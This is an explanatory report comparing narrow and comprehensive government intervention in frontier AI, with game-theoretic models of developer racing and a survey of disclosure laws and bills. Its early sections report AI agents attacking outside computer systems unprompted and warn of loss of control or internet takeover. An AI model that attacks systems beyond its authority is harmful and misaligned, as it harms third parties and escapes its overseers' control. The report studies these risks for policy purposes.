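# Narrow and comprehensive government intervention in frontier AI: effects on racing and on the concentration of power

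## What counts as a narrow or a comprehensive intervention

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those that companies are about to build. A narrow government intervention is a rule or commitment aimed at specified risks, such as a duty to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It leaves private companies to develop AI at their own pace. A comprehensive intervention covers development as a whole. The state sets its pace or direction, takes ownership of it, or decides who may do it. The choice between narrow and comprehensive intervention affects how hard companies and countries race each other and who holds the power that AI brings.

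A handful of developers, most of them American, build frontier AI in late 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary White House accord in September. Nvidia, which makes the chips, signed too. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described their performance as near the frontier and found that American businesses already use them widely. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

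Few companies can afford to train frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars before long, and thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. His view depends on the assumption that computing power will keep driving progress. If algorithms became efficient enough, more developers could train frontier models, and most of the measures below would become harder to enforce.

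Governments' reasons to consider acting include misuse, for example in cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop or reverse. Loss of control became a more concrete worry in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, concedes that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

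The other motives for intervention are theft and rivalry between states. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep a determined state out without government help. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. President Trump describes a contest with China that has a winner, a loser and no "second place". Misuse and loss of control are reasons to slow down, while rivalry is a reason to hurry. Theft matters for both, because it spreads the model's dangers and erases the owner's lead.

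### The range of interventions

The table below puts the main options in rough order of reach.

| Intervention | What the state decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and voluntary commitments | What it asks companies to report or promise | What to build, how fast and how safely; with a promise, also whether to keep it |
| Mandatory testing and security | Which tests a model must pass and how well the company must guard it | What to build, how fast, and how to meet the standard |
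| Speed limit | How fast capabilities, or the resources behind them, may grow | What to build within the limit and how to sell it |
| Soft nationalisation | Which work comes first and on what terms, through contracts, orders and conditions | Daily research, and whatever business the state's demands leave free |
| Single state-led project | The goal, the pace, the staff and who may use the models | Little at the frontier, beyond how to carry out its contracts |
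| Prohibition | Which systems nobody may build | What to build on the permitted side of the line |

The line between narrow and comprehensive interventions falls between mandatory testing, which is narrow, and speed limits on AI development, which are comprehensive. Speed limits count as comprehensive here because the state decides how fast development as a whole proceeds. They can look like ordinary regulation, since private companies still build the AI.

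The distinction between narrow and comprehensive intervention is not sharp in practice. Belfield sketched a path in which a company first notifies the government of a large training run, later has to submit a risk assessment, and eventually needs the regulator's approval to start. A duty to share test results can likewise become a requirement that a model pass tests before release. The company still chooses its projects at every stage, but a regulator that can refuse a training run has some control over the pace of development.

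Two American proposals from 2026 differ widely in scope. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. One sponsor praised its "targeted approach", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the end of the year, goes much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which they interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

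Soft nationalisation does not require a change of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the Act would let the government reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

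Conversely, a government can own part of a company but have little control over it. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile account of Trump's talk of a government stake in AI companies, reports that OpenAI was discussing 5%. A stake that size would give the state a claim on profits but would not by itself let officials direct research, so it is weak evidence of where a policy belongs in the table.

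A single state-led project could be purely national, or it could be the partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that Belfield outlined. A prohibition could cover all training above some size, or it could cover only systems meant to match people at every task and still allow specialised tools.

### Coverage, force and who does the building

Arguments about "government control of AI" tend to conflate three questions: how much of AI development a measure covers, whether it is binding, and who builds the AI. The answers can vary independently.

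An intervention's coverage depends partly on which stages of AI development it applies to. A rule may apply only when a company releases a model to the public, or it may extend to the company's own use of the model, the training run, or the research before it. This matters because, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, thieves can steal a model and its own developers can misuse it before any release.

A measure's breadth is separate from whether it is legally binding. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the results of their safety tests on large models but did not specify which tests to run. This requirement was binding but narrow, and it ended when the government revoked the order in January 2025. A voluntary pledge by all developers to slow down would cover all of AI development without legally binding anyone. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", which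 does not make it legally binding. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had objected in a letter to the Senate that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

Government can impose very heavy rules on AI development and still leave the work to private companies, and a state can build AI itself under hardly any rules. The MONITOR Act, another bill now before Congress, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. The measure is narrow because the company still picks its own projects and pace, but it is strict because the company can't release the model without approval.

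The "Manhattan Project-like program" recommended in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is comprehensive by any reading, since it would give the whole industry a national goal, public money and priority in supply. Yet the recommendation attaches no safety test, security standard or condition under which work must stop, so a developer could well find the programme less burdensome than the licence.

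### Racing and power concentration

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if rivals had to keep to the same pace. Speed alone does not prove that developers are racing, because fear of rivals must also be changing their behaviour. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) think this is happening. They describe strong competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

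Companies race for commercial advantage, and Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" in safety as a result. States race for military and economic standing. Each race intensifies the other, but a measure can affect one without affecting the other. For example, an American speed limit would hold American developers to a common pace but would not bind Chinese developers.

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over AI, and through it over other people, and that courts, legislatures, rivals and voters cannot check this control. The group might be the leadership of a company, the executive branch of a government, or a whole country in its dealings with others. People who fear different groups propose opposite remedies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants AI out of the hands of "oligarchs". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject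 Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats central management and state ownership as the danger.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest essay for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh takes all these dangers seriously. He thinks much of the risk comes from company leaders acting in secret. He considers the United States fairly resistant to a coup, but still worries that the executive branch could take sole control of the industry, and that a country could use its lead to impose its will on the rest of the world.

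A measure can reduce racing and increase power concentration at the same time. If Washington merged the American developers into one project, the race among them would end, but the executive would control the country's only frontier models, with no domestic competitor left for comparison. Marsh writes that if the government also put national resources into beating China, leaders could claim that strategy required exclusive access to the models and that openness would slow the country down. He adds that China might see where this was heading and escalate. He still prefers this course to leaving matters to the companies, because he thinks it extremely likely that at least one of them would rush into building a system it could not control. His first choice is an agreement between the United States and China that each side could verify.

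Competition law spreads power among companies by keeping them independent of each other, but it can also stop them from agreeing to slow down. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. That support could let a few large companies coordinate their pace, but it would also give them permission to act as a bloc.

### How the choice became a live one

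The 2024 proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. All 12 members supported the Commission's report, which was published on 19 November 2024. In the first of its 32 recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

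The first specific request was that Congress give the executive broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The second was that the defence secretary give AI-related goods a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the military supply system, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. Although the proposal echoes the wartime atomic bomb programme, these measures are closer to soft nationalisation than to a single state-led project. The text leaves open whether competing developers would merge.

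The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, replied the next day. Its president, Tegmark (2024), called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He reasoned that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself very quickly. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race would leave no time to find out, so the winner would have built a threat to its own security. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence instead.

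Later evidence supports part of this argument. Amodei reports that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Tegmark's claim that the leading experts agree is weaker, since Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to make very capable systems behave as intended. But Tegmark's case against racing does not depend on that consensus, because while the difficulty is unknown, a programme whose stated purpose is speed is a poor way to discover it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether a government project is desirable, but warns that a careless one could do more harm to national security than private development does now.

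In 2026 the argument moved towards binding rules and limits on pace. The employees' statement came in July and Amodei's essay in September, and other major developers supported his call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. That month, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and raised the possibility of an international institution to set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and pressed for practical solutions.

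Trump promised at the end of September that he would "never stifle" AI's growth, and his administration settled for the voluntary accord. Congress has since received stronger proposals, of which Hashim and colleagues counted three as serious in early December: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

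## Why developers race, and what a rule must change to slow them

The bills before Congress would slow developers only if they changed what a developer gains by hurrying. Several economists and AI researchers have built formal models of that gain. The models are simple and don't measure the real industry, but they separate the motives for racing, so we can see which ones a given rule would affect.

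### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

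Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when µ is small, because capability then differs little between teams and cutting corners can decide the race. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals this cost, which happens at

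s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by dropping precautions. When µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If it falls by half, the two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

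In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then see how far ahead of the runner-up it is, and the narrower its lead, the more it must cut corners on safety to stay ahead. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that this is an argument against monitoring developers' progress only in some races. Developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close. Compared with a race in which each developer knows only its own capability, the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the top score always wins.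 If customers can switch to a slightly later model, a small lead matters less, so public knowledge of who is ahead may reduce the danger.

In a stylised game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a company, but it suggests that a regulator should watch the developers in second and third place as closely as the leader.

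### The racing hurdle

Armstrong and colleagues treated the race as a single decision about safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models speed directly. Each developer chooses what share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to devote to making AI more capable. The race spans a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

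At any time during this period AI may escape human control, which would wipe out every developer's stake. The hazard is the monthly rate at which this happens. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay lowers the total by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability, but raises it by keeping dangerous systems in use for longer.

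Gan calls the total hazard that one more month of delay would remove "the value of a month", V. A developer accepts the month only if V reaches a minimum, the hurdle. The hurdle depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the market.
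- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. The rest is value that every surviving developer keeps.

The derivation has three steps.

1. **The cost of speed.** When one developer arrives a month earlier, only its own part of the industry's hazard rises. With N equal developers, that costs it V/N.
2. **The gain from speed.** Arriving a month earlier is worth r, because the payoff comes sooner. It also takes winning odds from the other N − 1 developers, which is worth κ(N−1)π/N to a developer that is level with them.
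3. **The balance.** The developer stops speeding up when V/N equals r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

A rule that sets the same research share for every developer changes both sides of the balance. The developers as a group bear the whole hazard, so they count V in full. Hurrying also gives them no advantage over each other, since one of them will win the prize at any pace. Discounting is the only remaining reason to hurry, so the hurdle falls to r.

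The baseline has three developers, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The first term of the hurdle is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. The value of κ is less extreme than the size of the hurdle might make it seem, because a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with one time in three if all are level.

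These percentages measure hazard, which is harder to picture than probability. At the racing pace, removing 8.3% of hazard would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A racing developer would wait a month only for a reduction at least that large, while developers under a common rule would wait a month for a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### What each measure changes

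The next table compares several measures in Gan's baseline. The 20- and 16-month lengths come from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the paper reports the other figures directly.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
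| All developers spend 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Arriving early no longer improves the odds of the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of racing only to 53.6%, because better safety makes each month of delay less valuable and developers speed up in response. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1%. If safety research became more productive, faster racing would cancel 26–34% of the benefit. Gan concludes that safety audits, such as those in the September accord, can reduce risk but will not slow the race.

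That conclusion applies to audits that don't change the prize for finishing first. A rule that kept unsafe models off the market, as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement might, could work differently, because a developer that finished first with a model it couldn't sell would win nothing. Developers would then need to pass the test as well as move fast. Gan does not model this case, and the rule's effect would depend largely on whether a developer could still profit from using an unapproved model internally.

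In the model, one developer slowing down alone achieves little. When one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. A pledge by all three would not hold either, because at the agreed pace each would gain by speeding up again.

Even a binding limit on the share of compute that goes into research has to be severe to slow progress much. Halving that share from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. Gan assumes that four times as much research compute doubles the pace, so halving it slows progress by less than a third. Compute also doubles every six months, so a developer with a smaller share soon has as much research compute as before. Over the 69 months of the common rule, total compute would grow about 2,900-fold. A limit on the absolute amount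 of research compute would not weaken as compute grows, but it would be harder on developers whose business is growing.

Even if the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, it would cut the risk to 47%, achieving about two-fifths of the unlimited rule's reduction.

Governments could also make it less valuable to be first. If κ were half its baseline value, developers would spend 8% of compute on research and the risk would fall to 49%, slightly lower than when three developers raise their safety shares to 25%. Rules that help customers switch to a later model might have some of this effect, and they would be narrow by any definition. Large government contracts for whichever developer leads would make being first more valuable. Doubling κ raises research spending to 95% of compute, the most the model allows, and raises the risk to 81%.

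In theory, the race would end if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, because they would all work from one shared frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each developer would weigh the full danger against its own impatience. Developers would then choose the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

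Gan lists three ways practice falls short of this ideal. Developers usually publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. They also keep some research private, and that research still helps them compete. Published findings also reach foreign rivals. Gan's list could also include open-weight models, which are a much weaker form of publication because a developer can release the weights and keep its training methods secret. The only catastrophe in the model is loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that criminals or terrorists would use what developers publish.

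The foreign rival is a problem for the common rule too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower country that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 12 months. A domestic rule that stretched takeoff to 69 months would begin with a near-complete stop, so it could not last long unless the follower made a matching commitment or learned much less from the leader. Domestic rules that slow the leader late in takeoff could raise global risk, because they let a racing follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

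### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Both are judgements, which Gan presents as illustrations. To set κ, Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on research and picks the value that makes this choice rational, rather than estimating κ from market data.

The model shows that if the danger is as high as 75% and developers know it, impatience and disregard for the risk they impose on others are too weak to explain such fast racing. But a developer that thought the danger was much lower would race even without a large prize, so the model can't show that the contest is what makes real developers hurry.

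Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If developers first have to count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only 39%. The figures differ because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will go three times as far for any private gain, including the prize, so the two effects multiply. The average of the two figures is 65%.

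At a baseline risk of 25%, the contest explains much less of the gap: 69% if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. A common rule would still lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%, so there is still a case for coordination, but more of the problem would come from developers ignoring the risk they impose on others. Charging each developer for that risk would then do more good than weakening the prize, if a regulator could measure the risk.

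If the baseline risk is below about 12%, the model explains the assumed pace without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the corresponding figure in the model should be higher. Still, someone who accepts the typical researcher's view has much less reason than the baseline suggests to blame the pace on the race for commercial leadership.

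In these results, delay helps only because people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure to risk, and even developers bound by a common rule would choose not to slow down. A speed limit that also deprived safety research of staff or compute could therefore fail to make AI safer.

Gan also fixes each developer's safety effort and ignores its income from customers during takeoff. This matters most for the test of higher safety shares. When developers spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on research, they have none left for customers. No real company could finance itself that way, so the figure of 53.6% probably overstates how far developers would speed up. When they spend only 10% on safety, research rises to 59% and the risk falls only to 67.5%, so the effect has the same direction even if companies don't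 abandon their customers.

Finally, the common rule in the model maximises the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would justify going slower, and the benefits of earlier medical or scientific advances, which would justify going faster. So the 69 months are what three self-interested companies would choose if they could bind each other, not an estimate of the best pace for society.

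### The number of developers

Adding developers raises the hurdle in Gan's model, since each developer bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result. Gan gives every new developer its own compute, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies and lets each one split its share between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, they put more of the pool into speed and the risk rises. The agreement between two models with such different assumptions is a better reason to believe the result than either model's numbers.

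They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that level, they expect a net benefit. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it. It also suggests that they may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone would free them from a race they would rather avoid.

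In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when there are more companies than the critical number. When there are fewer, companies spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, so a cap on compute could increase it. Nobody knows whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical number. A legislator who relied on this model would want to limit the number of competitors before limiting their resources, which would leave fewer companies in control of AI.

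Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single company. They expect that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals will slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one developer cuts its research drastically, but much less than a common rule would require. The disagreement is mostly about how much rivals would slow down, and neither paper has data on how companies have responded to a competitor's restraint.

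Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company facing competition may wait instead of rushing, so that its rivals bear the burden of discovering a new system's dangers. Companies race only if the advantage of being first outweighs this benefit of waiting, and a race to the bottom is more likely when their technologies are more similar.

### Whether developers could slow down without a rule

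In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, which makes voluntary restraint easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

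The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the hazard is smaller than the profit growth the companies would lose by slowing down together, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Above (1−g)α, it exceeds even the growth that one company would lose by slowing down alone. Endless racing is then no longer stable, and keeping pace with safety is.
- Between the two thresholds, either outcome can sustain itself. Both companies would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can get there by slowing down while the other keeps racing.

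Greater danger and faster progress in safety thus both make cooperation easier. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down when its rival is determined to race earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing, but that loss is enough to keep both companies racing indefinitely.

If the real industry is in the middle range, a rule could slow developers more easily than Gan's model implies. It would have to get them to slow down at the same time, and afterwards none of them would gain by speeding up alone. Public statements fit this reading. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements don't commit either company to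 a pause, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

Before the two companies can settle at the safe pace, the leader also has to hold back while its rival catches up. A company with a clear lead may refuse, and a government that sees the lead as a national asset may not want the company to agree.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company could speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that, when the danger is in the middle range and the hazard stays below a fixed ceiling, companies can sustain a safe pace only if the delay in detection does not exceed a certain maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by working inside companies and reporting on unreleased models.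 When the danger is low, even perfect monitoring would not produce restraint, because each company would prefer to race.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who saw knowledge of rivals as a hazard, but developers can do different things with that knowledge in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams make one choice and can use the knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also respond to a rival that breaks away, and expecting that response deters the rival. Monitoring is therefore more likely to help when it comes with an agreement or rule that developers could see someone breaking. Publishing a ranking of who is ahead without such an agreement or rule is closer to the situation Armstrong and colleagues feared.

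When companies don't trust each other, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can both help and hinder a joint stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and each company suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. Faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But it also tempts each company to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which can wreck a plan to stop together.

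In Fudenberg and Koh's example, at a moderate level of trust, a joint stop becomes unworkable once the average detection time falls below about 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.6 units. Between those two values, both companies race until disaster. The units don't correspond to real months, so a regulator can't use the example to decide how fast monitoring must be. But it shows that a modest improvement in transparency could make a voluntary pause less stable. A binding rule would avoid this problem if its penalties outweighed the gain from holding out, because a company would no longer profit by waiting to see whether its rival had really stopped.

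## Standards, testing and compliance monitoring

Penalties deter a developer from breaking a rule only if someone can detect the violation. A targeted regime therefore needs criteria for which developers it covers, duties to disclose or test, someone to check compliance, someone to receive the results, and a consequence for failure. State laws, a federal framework, a White House accord, two companies' proposals and three bills in Congress combine these parts differently, and some omit parts.

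### The case for starting narrow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026, Amodei explains why Anthropic long asked for so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or misbehave dangerously by itself, but much less clear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping that disclosures would supply the evidence for stricter rules. He thinks this evidence now exists, above all in the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

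A mistake in a narrow rule also does less damage. If regulators require the wrong test for biological risk, developers waste time on that test but their other work continues, whereas setting the wrong pace for the whole industry affects every use of AI. Companies under a narrow rule still choose their own projects and compete for customers, so officials don't have to decide which approach to AI is best.

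Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is as much an argument against waiting as against acting early. He worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. Gathering evidence before regulating works well only if the danger causes small incidents before it causes a catastrophe.

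### Which developers a rule covers

Most of the rules use training compute to determine which developers or models they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

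The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined compute with company size. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years.
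- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, over the same period.

Company size is easier to verify than training compute, because accountants already check revenue and spending. An inspector cannot determine training compute from a finished model, and needs the developer's training logs as well as data centre or cloud records to check those logs against. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model may not know how much compute was used to train the original.

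A compute threshold can also go out of date as algorithms become more efficient. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, regulators would need to lower the thresholds. The July summary mentions a power to raise them, which would avoid burdening more developers as large training runs become common, but no power to lower them.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar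 law, SB 315, in 2026.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide how strict that framework is. A developer can therefore break the law by missing demanding promises that a rival with an easily met, vague framework never made. The July FRONTIER bill would have partly fixed this problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

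The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way, and signing is a recognised way to show compliance. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories assess their most advanced models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office, and they must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act, so the maximum fine rises with the company's size, unlike in California.

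Anyone can check that a company has published a framework, but a regulator needs internal records or employees who are willing to talk to find out whether the company follows it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Employees know about such warnings, which are unlikely to appear in published documents.

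SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers, as did the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June. Its successor, the July FRONTIER bill, left that protection out. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because the bill set up a confidential reporting channel but did nothing to stop companies from firing employees who use it.

How much California's SB 53 achieves will depend on how the state enforces it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

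### The federal framework and the White House accord

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Its main product was a voluntary testing framework, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. A company can submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The government keeps the submission confidential, and the threshold for which models count as advanced is classified.

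A voluntary framework doesn't oblige a company to wait for test results, though the pressure to cooperate may be strong. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Secrecy makes both accounts hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a company submitted a model, what the testers found or whether the company changed anything as a result.

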